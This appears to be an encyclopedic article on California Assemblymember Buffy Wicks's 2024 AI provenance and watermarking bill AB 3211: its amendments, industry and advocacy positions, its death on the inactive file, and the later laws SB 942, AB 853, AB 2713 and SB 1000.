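# Buffy Wicks and AB 3211, California's 2024 bill on AI content provenance and watermarking

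## Buffy Wicks, deepfakes and the ways to trace digital content

Buffy Wicks is a Democratic member of the California State Assembly whose district runs along the east side of San Francisco Bay, from Oakland to Richmond. In 2024 she wrote AB 3211, the California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards Act, a bill to let people find out where online pictures, video and audio come from. It would have imposed requirements on makers of generative AI systems (programs that produce new images, sound or text), camera and phone manufacturers, and large online platforms. The Assembly passed it with no votes against, but the session ended in August 2024 before the full Senate had voted, and the bill died. Several of its ideas have since become California law through other bills.

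Before entering the Legislature, Wicks organised rallies against the Iraq War, worked for Howard Dean in 2004 and joined Barack Obama's first presidential campaign early. CalMatters' *Buffy Wicks*, a profile by the Sacramento news organisation, credits her as an architect of the Obama campaign's grassroots model. She then became deputy director of the White House Office of Public Engagement and returned to the campaign for Obama's re-election. Ballotpedia's *Buffy Wicks* lists a later job that bears on her technology bills, as California campaign director of Common Sense Kids Action, a children's advocacy group. In November 2018 she won an open Assembly seat against a fellow Democrat, Jovanka Beckles, with about 54 percent of the vote. She chaired the Assembly's housing committee for two years and is still best known for her work on housing. In late 2023 she took over the Appropriations Committee,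 which reviews bills that cost the state money, and the California State Assembly's *Biography* lists her as its chair.

### The harms behind the bill

Wicks gave her reasons for the bill in a statement to the committees that heard it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024) records that she cited financial scams, sexual imagery made without the consent of the person shown, disinformation (especially about elections and public health) and the erosion of trust in online information generally. Her remedy was disclosure, because a fake would be harder to pass off as real if viewers could see where a picture came from.

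The committee's staff cited four cases of fabricated or manipulated content. In Hong Kong, a company lost $25.6 million after an employee joined a video call on which every other participant, including the chief financial officer, was a deepfake. At a California middle school, students circulated digitally manipulated images of sixteen eighth-graders. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording spread in which a leading candidate seemed to boast of rigging the vote. He lost, but that does not prove the recording cost him the election. In January 2024, between 5,000 and 20,000 New Hampshire residents got phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary, though it is not known how many stayed home.

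Of these cases, a provenance label would have helped most with the Slovak recording, because it spread on social media to strangers who had no way to check it. A label on a social media post would not help an employee on a private video call or a voter answering the phone. A sexual deepfake humiliates its victim even when everyone knows it is fake, although a mark naming the system that made it could help investigators.

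Convincing fakes also make real recordings easier to deny. Once people know that AI can fabricate a video, someone caught on a genuine one can claim that it is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024) raised it as a problem for court evidence, since a judge may face both forged recordings and false claims that real recordings are forged. Labelling fakes only partly solves the problem, because a person with a real recording also needs a way to show that it is real.

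### Five ways to trace a picture

An AI image generator can turn a typed description into a picture of a flooded street that looks as convincing on a small screen as a resident's phone photo of a real flood. Engineers have five main techniques for telling the two apart, but each can fail.

**Metadata** is descriptive information stored with a file. The resident's photograph might carry the phone's model, the time, and the coordinates of the street. An image generator can also write its name and version into its pictures, if its developer cooperates. When metadata is present and accurate, it shows immediately where the file came from. But anyone with ordinary software can rewrite it, and a screenshot doesn't preserve it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) also points out that metadata can contain personal information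 about whoever made or changed the file. For example, the coordinates of a photograph taken at home can reveal the address.

**Digital signatures** reveal tampering. The phone computes a short value from the photograph and its metadata, and that value changes if even one pixel changes. The phone then uses a secret key to turn the value into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. If someone later alters the time or paints out a car, the check fails. A valid signature proves who vouches for the information and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the information is true. Someone could display the AI-generated flood on a good monitor and photograph it, and the phone would sign that photograph like any other. Signatures are also usually stored with the metadata, so the same screenshot removes both, and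 a missing signature proves nothing.

**Watermarks** are embedded in the content itself. They can be visible logos, but AB 3211 called for imperceptible marks. A generator can shift the brightness of many pixels by amounts too small to notice, in a pattern that a matching decoder detects statistically. Because the pattern is part of the picture, it can remain after the metadata is gone. Google's SynthID works this way. It began with images, and by May 2024 Google had extended it to audio, video and text. A detected watermark is good evidence that a particular company's system produced or processed the picture.

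But hiding a message takes room. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection illustrated this with a hypothetical watermark that places the word "banana" ten times in a document. The repeated word would hardly be noticeable in a text of tens of thousands of words, but it would take up a noticeable share of a hundred-word snippet. Small images have the same problem.

Watermarks can also be removed by screenshots, file compression and editing programs. People need a public decoder to check for watermarks, but an attacker can use it too, making small changes to a picture until the decoder no longer detects the mark. Forgery may be a worse problem. Someone can feed the resident's real photograph of the flood into an image generator and get it back unchanged except for a watermark that falsely labels it as AI-generated. TechNet and NetChoice, trade groups that opposed the bill, told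 the California Senate Judiciary Committee that University of Maryland researchers had broken every watermarking method then available and had inserted false marks into images. The groups had an interest in making this argument, but the Assembly committee's staff had described the same weaknesses two months earlier.

**Fingerprint databases** keep a record of each generated image instead of adding a mark to the file. When a generator produces an image, the company computes a value from it and stores that value with a note of when and how its system made the image. If a journalist later submits a copy, the database computes the value again and looks for a match. Some fingerprints match only identical files, while others tolerate resizing or light edits. A match shows that the company's system produced this picture or one very like it, and removing the metadata does not prevent a match. But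 the database has no record of pictures from companies that do not take part, or from software running on somebody's own computer. Heavy editing can prevent a match, and loose matching can confuse two similar photographs. A company that records everything its users make also has to keep their identities out of the record.

**After-the-fact detectors** are machine-learning models that look for subtle, systematic differences between AI output and human work and return an estimate, typically a probability. They need no cooperation from whoever made the picture, so they are the only one of the five techniques that can help when a picture has no mark, signature or database entry. But their results are weak proof, because they are only estimates and new generators leave different traces. Errors also add up quickly on a large platform. A detector that wrongly flags one genuine photograph in a hundred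 would mislabel 10,000 out of every million genuine photographs. Senate staff noted in 2024 that many existing tools were inaccurate and produced false positives.

### C2PA

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group that publishes a technical standard of the same name. In 2024, the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed Adobe, Google and Microsoft among the companies behind C2PA, and reported that OpenAI had announced it would add C2PA metadata to images made with ChatGPT and its DALL-E 3 image model.

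The standard combines metadata with digital signatures. A camera or an AI system attaches a signed record of how it made the file. If someone edits the picture in a program that follows the standard, the program adds and signs an entry describing the change. The viewer's software can check the signatures and show the history. It might show that the resident's photograph was taken on a certain phone and then cropped, and that the flood image was generated by a named AI system.

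A common format matters because a platform cannot practically support a different reader for every camera and AI company. People can remove C2PA data, as they can any metadata, but engineers can pair it with a watermark or fingerprint so that someone who has a copy of the picture without the metadata can still find the record.

### Marking the fake and marking the real

AB 3211 combined the two strategies behind California's approach. AI companies would mark synthetic content as synthetic, and cameras and phones would mark their recordings as authentic. Platforms would then show viewers any marks they found. The Assembly committee's staff, who described this as labeling AI output "fake" and recordings "real", argued that "there is no real alternative" because nobody could build a tool that identified AI content perfectly.

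Marking synthetic content is meant to counter deception. It works on the mass of AI-generated content if the company behind the generator complies and nobody removes the mark. But the people most determined to deceive have the most reason to remove marks or to choose a system that never adds them. If viewers come to assume that every fake is labelled, an unlabelled fake may even seem more credible.

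Marking recordings is aimed more at the liar's dividend. When an official says that the flood never happened, the resident can point to a signed photograph, which is useful even if some fakes go undetected. But this only works if the device signed the photograph. Older photographs will have no signature, and neither will pictures from people who switch the feature off, perhaps because they are filming the police and do not want anyone to trace the file to them. The mark also shows only that a device recorded something, so "real" is too strong a word for it, as the example of the photographed monitor shows.

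Under either strategy, it remains unclear what to make of a picture without any mark, and a great many pictures will be unmarked for years. Wicks told the Senate committee that no system was perfect and that the aim was to make deception much harder. The Assembly committee's staff noted that no single industry standard for watermarking existed in 2024 and reported that Wicks hoped, partly by design, to push companies into developing one by requiring a good-faith effort. California has since pursued the same plan through several laws.

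### How a bill moves through the Legislature

A California bill needs an author in the 80-member Assembly or the 40-member Senate. It often has an outside sponsor too, and AB 3211's was the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy. The bill goes first to one or more policy committees, which examine its substance and can press for amendments in return for their approval. McCormick (2026), in *Before a California Bill Gets a Vote*, describes the significant power that Assembly Rules Committee chair Blanca Pacheco has over which bills get hearings and how quickly they move.

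Bills that would cost the state money then go to that chamber's Appropriations Committee. The committee puts the expensive ones on its suspense file and later decides on them all together. It releases some to the floor, often with amendments, and holds the rest, most of which go no further. A released bill needs a majority of the chamber's full membership, 41 votes in the Assembly or 21 in the Senate, and then goes through the same stages in the other chamber. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must vote to accept the changes. The governor can then sign the bill, veto it or let it become law without a signature.

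California's legislative sessions last two years, and a bill can die at the end of one without being voted down. *Urgency clauses in budget legislation* (Sisney, 2026) quotes the state constitution, which bars either house from passing most bills on or after September 1 of an even-numbered year. Urgency measures are among the exceptions, but they generally need a two-thirds vote in each house. An ordinary bill in 2024 had to pass by midnight on August 31.

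A bill can clear every committee and still miss that deadline. If its author lacks the votes or the time, or runs into late opposition, the author can have it moved to the inactive file, the list of bills taken off a chamber's floor agenda. In the first year of a session, the author can bring the bill back the following January, but a bill still inactive at the end of the second year dies.

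## What AB 3211 required, and how objections changed it

The California Legislature amended AB 3211 six times between March and August 2024. The June 10 version of *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024), which the Senate Judiciary Committee examined, covered text as well as images, video and audio, and its first requirements would have taken effect in February 2025. The final version, dated August 23, dropped text and gave every company until July 1, 2026 to comply. Wicks had accepted the later date in June, when the committee wanted to give the technology time to advance and legislators a chance to revise the law in 2025.

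TechNet led the industry opposition, together with NetChoice, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). They mainly argued that Wicks was writing immature technology into law. Oakland Privacy, a privacy advocacy group, offered in April to support the bill if Wicks amended it, but by June it opposed the bill as too broad. The largest changes came in amendments on August 22, which, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2024), "substantially narrowed and restructured the bill".

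### Marks on AI-generated content

The June version of the bill required generative AI providers to put an "imperceptible and maximally indelible" watermark in everything their systems produced or significantly modified. "Maximally indelible" meant as hard to remove as the best current techniques and industry standards allowed. The requirement applied to providers of any size, from a student releasing a small model to OpenAI. If an item was too small to hold all the required information, the provider had to try to include the most important parts first, starting with the fact that the content was synthetic and then the provider's name.

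Dean Ball called this standard a constantly moving target in *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill*. If the industry settled on a watermark in July 2026 and somebody invented a stronger one six months later, it was unclear whether every company would have to switch, and by when. In *California's Other Big AI Bill*, a longer version for his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball imagined a watermark that was harder to remove only because users could never download the image. Read literally, the bill might have forced companies to adopt it. Wicks saw the pressure to improve as a strength. She told the Senate committee that standards had to keep improving to stay ahead of people trying to evade them, but she did not address the cost of switching.

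The August version required only that provenance data be "difficult to remove or disassociate". Providers could take into account the accuracy of the data, the quality of the picture and accepted industry standards. They could choose between a watermark, signed metadata and a fingerprint linked to a stored record. The duty applied only to systems able to produce content that a reasonable person would mistake for a depiction of real people, objects, places or events. That excluded one of Ball's examples, a model that generates DNA sequences, which the June wording had apparently covered as a kind of text.

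TechNet had pressed hardest to remove text from the bill. TechNet's *Floor Alert AB 3211 (Wicks)* (2024), written about the April version, stated that no program could watermark text. Google announced one in May, and TechNet weakened its claim in a letter of June 11, 2024, calling the technique "still in its infancy". The objection still had some merit because a text watermark depends on the choice of words. As Ball pointed out, someone who edits a chatbot's answer can therefore destroy the mark without knowing it was there. The June version had also listed academic dishonesty among the harms, but this was removed along with text.

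Providers also had to give the public a free tool for reading their marks. The August version let them rely on another company's tool and limit access to the decoder so that attackers could not use it to practise removing marks. But it also called for a publicly accessible tool where technically feasible, and did not specify how to reconcile that with limited access.

As a second way to identify AI content, the June version required any system that could produce "potentially deceptive content" to store a fingerprint of each such item in a searchable online database. The term covered anything a person could reasonably mistake for human work, so Ball thought a developer might have to record nearly everything its system produced. The August version dropped the database and kept fingerprinting only as one of the permitted techniques.

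### Testing, failure reports and chatbots

The June version required providers to hire outside experts to attack their watermarks before releasing any new AI system, and every year afterwards. The experts would check whether people could easily remove the marks, and whether the system could put false marks on real content. The August version dropped the outside experts and the annual tests. Providers had to test only before releasing a new marking tool or method, following guidelines from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. They then had 90 days to send the full results to California's Department of Technology.

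The last of these duties drew an objection that Wicks did not resolve. TechNet's *CA AB 3211 Senate Floor Letter Oppose* (2024), dated August 26, warned that a full report of a system's weak points would also help attackers. It asked for permission to redact sensitive details and for an exemption from public records requests. The final text protected trade secrets and let a provider refuse a university's request for a report if sharing it would weaken the marks. It had no equivalent exception for reports to the state.

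The bill had also required providers to report serious failures in their marks to the department within 96 hours of discovering them, up from 24 hours in the April version, and to warn other providers with similar weaknesses. The August version replaced this with a requirement that test reports cover any "material, systemic failures". If users discovered a flaw a year after release, a provider that kept using the same marking method would have had no further test report in which to disclose it.

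The August amendments removed all of the bill's chatbot requirements. The June version would have required a chatbot to disclose that it generated synthetic content and get the user's consent before each conversation, and to repeat the disclosure at the end of a phone call. Ball compared the consent requirement to the cookie notices on European websites and noted that it would apply every time someone spoke to Siri. He generally supported laws that make AI systems identify themselves, so the amendments went further than his objection when they removed the disclosure requirement too.

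### Open-weight models and removal tools

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The March version would have banned open-source systems if users could remove their watermarking. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dropped that ban in April, after its staff concluded that it would effectively outlaw open-source generative AI in California and hurt small businesses that build on such models.

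But the June version still prohibited websites from hosting a system for download unless the system put maximally indelible watermarks in its output. Ball argued that Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, might have to take down most of its generative models. The fingerprint database was an even harder problem, because when someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer never sees the pictures and so cannot compute their fingerprints.

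Dropping the database solved that second problem. The final wording also made compliance easier for hosting sites. A system no longer had to place marks itself, but it had to allow its provider to apply them "to the greatest extent possible", using another company's technology if necessary. A site could probably have kept a model online if a suitable marking tool existed for it.

A developer of any size still had to apply provenance data to content produced by any system it made available. But a user could download the model, delete the marking step and generate unmarked pictures. That user would not be a "provider", because the definition covered only people who make a system publicly available, and the bill did not settle whether the original developer would be responsible. The June version required developers of downloadable models to test whether users could disable the marking, but the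 August version no longer specifically required that test.

Wicks also wanted to keep watermark-removal tools off the market. The March version of the bill covered any tool capable of removing watermarks from synthetic content, which could have included ordinary screenshot software. By June, it covered only tools designed to remove them. The final version applied only if removal was the tool's primary purpose and was reasonably likely to deceive consumers about where the content came from. This protected photo-editing software, but people could still use that software to remove watermarks.

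### Cameras and phones

The rules for recording devices changed less. New cameras, phones and other recorders sold in California had to let users mark what they recorded. Users could choose what information to include, and the default settings had to leave out personal information such as location. The device had to explain the settings on first use and show when marking was on. Manufacturers also had to offer an update for older devices if that was technically feasible. The August version added "and secure" to that condition.

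The April version had been riskier for privacy. It provided for a watermark that named the manufacturer and was on by default, and a second that could include the user's name and was off by default. By June, Wicks had combined them into a single optional watermark.

TechNet objected that only a handful of devices on the market could mark their recordings, and doubted whether any video cameras could. It proposed that each manufacturer offer at least one product with the feature, so that customers who did not want it would not have to pay for it. Wicks kept the requirement for every new device. She also left "recording device" undefined, and Ball observed that the term might include laptop webcams, video doorbells and even fMRI machines, which record brain activity. The final version limited marking to content captured "by natural persons", which might have excluded a doorbell that records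 automatically, but manufacturers could not have been sure.

### Online platforms

In June, the platform rules covered social networks, search engines, messaging services and other sites with at least 1 million California users. These platforms had to label content as fully synthetic, partly synthetic, nonsynthetic, nonsynthetic with minor changes, or lacking a watermark. They also had to look for AI content that carried no mark, and give other platforms and the state fingerprints of the fakes they detected. If they found no provenance data, they had to ask the uploader whether the content was synthetic and label it as of unknown provenance. They also had to offer people a way to sign their own work.

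TechNet said that a platform could mark content made with its own AI tools, but that no platform could reliably detect AI content that users brought from elsewhere. It also argued that a platform would have to ask for identification to confirm that a human had made something, although the bill called for signing options that did not reveal personal information.

The August version removed the duties to search for unmarked fakes, question uploaders, provide signatures and share fingerprints. It also raised the threshold to 2 million monthly California users. Platforms still had to label any machine-readable provenance data they detected in synthetic content, and let viewers tap the label for details. They had to label everything without readable data "unknown provenance". They also had to add their own name and the time of posting to all content, and the words "unknown creation process" if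 the content arrived without data.

This wording weakened Wicks's plan to mark real recordings. The June version required platforms to display provenance data on content generally, but the final version mentioned only data in *synthetic* content. If someone turned on provenance marking on their phone and posted a signed photograph, the platform would have had no clear duty to show the signature, though the photograph would have avoided the "unknown provenance" label.

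Of the two pictures of a flooded street described earlier, one is AI-generated and was posted by someone who had removed its mark. The other is a resident's genuine photograph, taken with marking switched off. Under the June version, the platform would have found no mark on either picture and run a detector on both. The detector might have caught the fake, but it might also have wrongly flagged the photograph. The platform would also have asked both people whether their pictures were synthetic, and the person who posted the fake could have lied. If the detector found nothing, both pictures would have been labelled as being of unknown provenance. But if the fake came from a provider that followed the law, a journalist could have searched the provider's database for its fingerprint and perhaps found a match.

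Under the August version, both pictures would have received the same "unknown provenance" label, and the platform would have had no duty to investigate further. A journalist could have found a stored fingerprint only if the provider had chosen to keep one. The final bill was easier for platforms to follow, but it would not have helped viewers tell the two pictures apart.

Neither version of the bill required platforms to treat unmarked content as authentic. This qualifies Ball's fear that platforms would label a fake without a watermark as authentic, "presumably with a pleasant green badge". Under the June version, removing the watermark from the picture in the example would not have been enough to get that label, though someone might have obtained it by adding a false signature.

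### Penalties and enforcement

The June version of the bill set a penalty of up to $1 million or 5 percent of the violator's annual global revenue, whichever was greater. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calculated that a single violation could have cost Meta $6.7 billion, based on its 2023 revenue. TechNet argued that a platform trying in good faith to meet impossible requirements could lose 5 percent of its revenue, while under another California bill someone who deliberately spread a deceptive election deepfake would be liable only for damages.

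In the Senate Judiciary Committee, Wicks agreed to reduce the maximum penalty to $50,000 per violation, or $500,000 if the violation was intentional or grossly negligent. The August 23 amendments cut these maximums to $25,000 and $100,000. Large platforms still faced some risk, because the bill did not define what counted as one violation. If each unlabelled post counted separately, a thousand missed posts could cost a platform up to $25 million.

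The Department of Technology would have imposed the fines, although its main job is to oversee the state's own computer systems. It estimated that it would need 12 permanent staff. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses reported a possible cost in the "tens of millions of dollars annually", but the department's itemised budget came to $3.1 million a year after the first year. The June version ordered the department to write detailed regulations, but the final version did not, so companies would have had less guidance on what counted as "difficult to remove".

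### Too early or too broad?

TechNet's claim that the technology was premature concerned both how easily marks could be removed and how well they could be read. Its point about removal was well supported, since the Assembly committee's staff and Ball also considered marks easy to remove. Wicks had conceded that no system was perfect, and she relied on testing and disclosure to back up the marks. That might be enough for AI pictures that people share casually, but it would do little to stop a skilled propagandist.

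The industry's objections to reading marks were less convincing. In February 2024, Meta committed to labelling images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads when it detected standard signs that they were AI-generated. By August, TechNet conceded that labelling might be "close to technically feasible" for images, though not for video or audio. The final bill no longer required platforms to detect unmarked fakes, which is much harder than reading a mark.

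In September 2025, TechNet (2025) still told legislators that industry standards were under development, this time to oppose Wicks's next provenance bill, AB 853. This was a lobbying position and included no measurements of how well watermarks worked. Legislators did give camera makers more time. Their duties under AB 853 start in 2028, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so TechNet's timing objection may have been strongest for cameras. The University of Maryland attacks that TechNet cited in 2024 are not evidence of how well newer watermarks survive in 2026.

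Oakland Privacy wanted Wicks to focus on especially troublesome content and to use more technology-neutral language. The August version largely met the second request by letting providers choose their technique. It also exempted systems that could not produce realistic content, but a harmless AI picture of a kitchen in a furniture advertisement would still have needed provenance data. Some of this breadth is justified, because a provider cannot predict whether a generated picture of a flood will illustrate a novel or spread panic, and marking only harmful content would miss many pictures that people later misuse. That does not justify labeling every unmarked holiday photograph "unknown provenance". TechNet had warned that people would start to ignore labels that appeared everywhere. Oakland Privacy and the industry coalition were both still listed as opponents when Senate staff checked on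 August 25.

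## How AB 3211 died, and the provenance laws that passed

By the last week of August 2024, AB 3211 had the support of three large technology companies whose trade group had attacked it in April, but the full Senate never voted on it. A narrower bill by another legislator became law instead, and Wicks has since extended that law to cover platforms and cameras.

### Who backed the bill

The bill's sponsor, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED), is a project of California Common Cause, which campaigns on elections and open government. CITED told legislators that federal efforts had been weak and that the European Union was leading with its AI Act. CITED had also taken advice from EU regulators who worked on that act. In April 2024, only four other organisations had registered support. One of them, the California Voter Foundation, saw provenance labels as a continuation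 of the state's campaign finance disclosure laws, which also help voters judge what they are told.

By August 25 the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed 19 supporters of the bill, including the large labour union SEIU California, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors, the Center for Countering Digital Hate and several community organising groups. The list also included OpenAI, Adobe and Digimarc, which sells digital watermarking.

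Digimarc's chief product officer, Ken Sickles, had testified for the bill in June. In *Statement from Digimarc CPO Ken Sickles from the California Senate Judiciary Committee* (Sickles, 2024), he called for watermarks on all content, whether AI-generated or human-made, and for devices that could both add and read them. The June version's watermarking requirement would have created many potential customers for Digimarc. Sickles gave the senators no figures on how well watermarks resist removal, the main technical dispute about the bill.

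### Why three AI companies came round

The Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe, wrote to the Assembly's privacy committee in April 2024 to object to AB 3211. It complained that the bill covered too much content, made companies provide tools for checking watermarks, and had an "unworkable" system for reporting failures, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft, and Adobe Back California's AI Watermarking Bill* (Jackson, 2024). ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules* adds that the group accepted watermarks as one part of transparency.

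PetaPixel's *Adobe and OpenAI Support California Bill Requiring Labels on AI Images* (2024) attributes the word "unworkable" to the companies, but it came from the trade group's letter. A trade group can oppose a bill even if some members object to it less than others. Adobe, for example, told Jackson that it had always shared the bill's goal and had given technical advice while Wicks was developing it.

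In late August all three companies wrote in support. Tong reported in *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had argued in a letter to Wicks that provenance rules were especially important in an election year. At the time OpenAI was opposing SB 1047, a much better-known California bill on AI safety. Microsoft was not on the Senate staff's August 25 list, but journalists had seen its letter by August 28.

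The amendments of August 22 and 23 are the most likely reason for the change. They addressed most of the Software Alliance's complaints, including those about the range of content covered and the deadline for reporting failures. Jackson also concluded that the amendments appeared to have satisfied the companies.

The amended bill suited all three companies partly because they belonged to C2PA. The August version accepted signed metadata of the kind C2PA had standardised, so they could have met much of the marking requirement with technology they already had, while competitors that had never marked their output would have had to start. But Adobe and Microsoft had helped set up C2PA well before the April letter, so membership alone cannot explain the change.

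### From 62–0 to the inactive file

The Assembly passed AB 3211 62–0 on May 22, 2024, with 18 members not voting. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 8–2 on June 18, the Governmental Organization Committee 10–2 on June 25, and the Appropriations Committee 4–2 on August 15. All the no votes came from Republicans, who held less than a quarter of the Senate's seats, too few to defeat the bill on their own.

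On August 31, the last day of the session, the bill went to the inactive file "at the request of Senator Gonzalez", according to CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024). The entry gives no reason. Lena Gonzalez was the Senate's majority leader. Her request is not evidence that she opposed the bill, because Wicks, as a member of the Assembly, could not make it on the Senate floor herself. The Senate never voted on the bill.

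Several explanations are plausible, but all are inferences. The Legislature may have run out of time. The Senate's agenda for that day listed about 50 Assembly bills awaiting a vote, six of them by Wicks, and because the Senate had rewritten AB 3211 nine days earlier, the Assembly would have had to approve the new text before midnight. Wicks may also have been short of the 21 votes she needed, since some Democrats may have been reluctant to vote for a bill that TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed. Or legislators may have wanted to avoid overlapping laws, since they were passing another provenance bill that same week and large AI companies would have faced two sets of rules if both had become law.

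### SB 942, the narrower bill

The other bill was SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, by Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator from Menlo Park. It applied only to companies whose generative AI systems had more than 1 million monthly visitors or users and were publicly accessible in California. AB 3211 had no such threshold for AI providers.

Becker's bill gave these companies three main duties:

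- They had to put a latent disclosure in every image, video or audio clip their systems created. It had to identify the company, the system and its version, and the time of creation, and include a unique identifier.
- They had to offer users the option of adding a visible label, which the law calls a manifest disclosure.
- They had to provide a free tool with which anyone could check whether the company's system had made or altered a piece of content.

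The latent disclosure had to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". The first half sounds stricter than AB 3211's final "difficult to remove", but the second half gives companies a defence if such a marking isn't feasible. A company that licensed its system to others also had to require them by contract to keep the marking working. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), a company that learned a licensee had disabled the marking had 96 hours to revoke the licence.

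SB 942 set a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counted each day of a violation separately, so a company that ignored a duty for a year would owe about $1.8 million. The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue to collect it. AB 3211 would have left enforcement to the Department of Technology.

SB 942 placed no duties on platforms or camera makers. Someone who saw the AI-generated picture of a flooded street on social media would have had to suspect that it was fake, guess which company's system had made it, and check it with that company's tool, which few people would do. The law also didn't help a resident with a real photograph of a flood, because it did nothing to mark recordings as authentic.

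### AB 853: platforms, model-hosting sites and cameras

In 2025 Wicks introduced AB 853 to fill those gaps, again with CITED as sponsor. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill used elements of AB 3211. They treated SB 942 as covering the labelling of AI content, but not the marking of real recordings or the display of marks on platforms.

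**Platforms.** From January 1, 2027, large online platforms must detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, show users what they find, and let users inspect it. They may not knowingly remove it. The law covers social media, file-sharing sites, search engines and services that can send a message to more than 100 people at once, if they had more than 2 million monthly users during the previous year. A July 2025 draft had also listed advertising networks and web browsers.

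Assembly staff thought the platform duties were feasible, partly because Meta was already reading C2PA data to label AI images, though it did not let users see the data.

Also from January 1, 2027, the law restricts sites that offer downloads of generative AI systems that do not put the required disclosures in their output. The July draft would have applied to any website that made such a system available for use. The final definition covers only sites that offer the source code or model weights for download, as Hugging Face does.

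Makers of recording devices, such as cameras and phones, have until 2028 to comply. The July draft required devices to offer a latent disclosure recording the manufacturer, the device, and the date and time. It would be on by default, and users could switch it off. Under AB 3211, marking would have been a setting that users could choose to turn on. The default matters a great deal because most people never look for such a setting.

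Wicks agreed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee to postpone the camera rules by two years because the technology was not yet widely available. In April 2025, Assembly staff had found that Nikon and Leica had developed cameras that could embed provenance data, but that no smartphone on the market could. Staff still considered cameras a good target for regulation because regulators would have only a limited number of manufacturers to supervise, while anyone can run an open-source image generator.

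AB 853 also delayed SB 942's start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026. The National Law Review reports that the delay was meant to match the timetable for the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act.

The Assembly passed AB 853 by 58 votes to 2. When the Senate Judiciary Committee considered the bill in July 2025, its supporters included Consumer Reports, TechEquity Action, the Transparency Coalition and Truepic, a company that sells image authentication. OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe were not listed as supporters. The opponents were TechNet, the CCIA, the Consumer Technology Association and a small privacy group, California Civil Liberties Advocacy.

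The Consumer Technology Association argued that Wicks was legislating before the tools for compliance were widely available. TechNet and the CCIA objected that the bill, by regulating only large platforms, would miss the fringe sites least likely to follow provenance standards voluntarily. That is true, and someone spreading a fake can start on one of those sites. But a fake usually needs a large platform to reach a large audience, so it makes sense to regulate the large platforms first.

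### The law takes effect, and changes again

SB 942's duties began on August 2, 2026, although *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Senator Josh Becker, dates them a day earlier. The announcement says the EU's parallel rules for marking AI-generated content began on August 2. It also quotes the chairs of the working group that drew up the EU's marking and detection rules, who said California's law had been "instrumental" in helping them define and negotiate those rules. CITED had itself borrowed from the EU for AB 3211 two years earlier.

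The original version of the law was in force for about two months. On September 30, 2026, Wicks's AB 2713 and Becker's SB 1000 also became law.

#### AB 2713

AB 2713 revises the platform rules before they take effect. It began as a placeholder about the wording of court documents, then was briefly a bill to raise the penalty to $5,500. Wicks dropped that increase and focused the bill on how users inspect provenance data.

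AB 853 had given platforms three ways to let users do this, including letting them download a copy of the content with the data attached. For a song or a film clip, that would mean handing out copies of a copyrighted work. Under the final text of AB 2713, published by CalMatters (2026), users download only the provenance data, subject to federal copyright law. These edits suggest that the bill responded to concerns about piracy. The data must also come in a format that people cannot easily attach to unrelated content. Otherwise somebody could take the record from a real photograph and add it to a fake.

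An earlier draft required platforms to show people whether content was AI-generated or captured by a device. The final text requires them to show whether any provenance data or signature identifies it that way, so a platform passes on what a mark indicates without having to vouch for it. Platforms can also ignore marks that do not work with a widely adopted standard, so most will probably concentrate on C2PA.

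This restores the requirement to display marks on real recordings, which AB 3211 no longer included by the end. From 2027, if the resident posts a signed photograph of the flood, the platform must show that a camera or phone captured it. If neither the photograph nor the AI-generated picture has a mark, the platform does not have to investigate or label them "unknown provenance", but it must let users find out whether any provenance data is present.

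#### SB 1000

SB 1000 made larger changes to the rules for AI companies. It passed the Senate 33–1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000*, and took effect immediately as an urgency measure. Its final text (CalMatters, 2026) removes the threshold of 1 million users, so developers of any size now have the same basic duty as OpenAI to mark AI output, as they would have had under AB 3211. SB 1000 goes further than AB 3211 in one respect, because it has no exception for systems that cannot produce realistic content. Even a program that draws only cartoons must mark them.

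Small developers can direct users to another organisation's checking tool instead of building one, and they do not have to mark content after minor changes such as cropping or adjusting the brightness.

The bill also ended the duty to offer a visible label. The Legislature said it was concerned that visible and hidden information might conflict, which would damage trust in both. The loss is probably small, because SB 942 let users choose whether to add the label, and someone who wanted to deceive people would not have added one.

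SB 1000 partly settles who is responsible when somebody disables a system's marking, which AB 3211 left open for open-weight models. If a developer knows that an identifiable licensee has done this, it has 72 hours to either end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If it does neither, the developer must tell the attorney general. But developers do not have to monitor licensees, and this process is unlikely to identify an anonymous user who downloads a model and deletes the marking step.

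SB 942 exempted services that offered only their own video games, television, films or interactive experiences. SB 1000 keeps that exemption only for video games and adds another, until 2029, for AI systems designed mainly to help people with disabilities. A company that falsely claims the disability exemption faces a penalty of $50,000 per violation, ten times the usual amount.

### AB 3211 compared with current law

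The table compares the August 23, 2024 version of AB 3211 with the law as it stood in December 2026.

| | AB 3211, final version | Current law |
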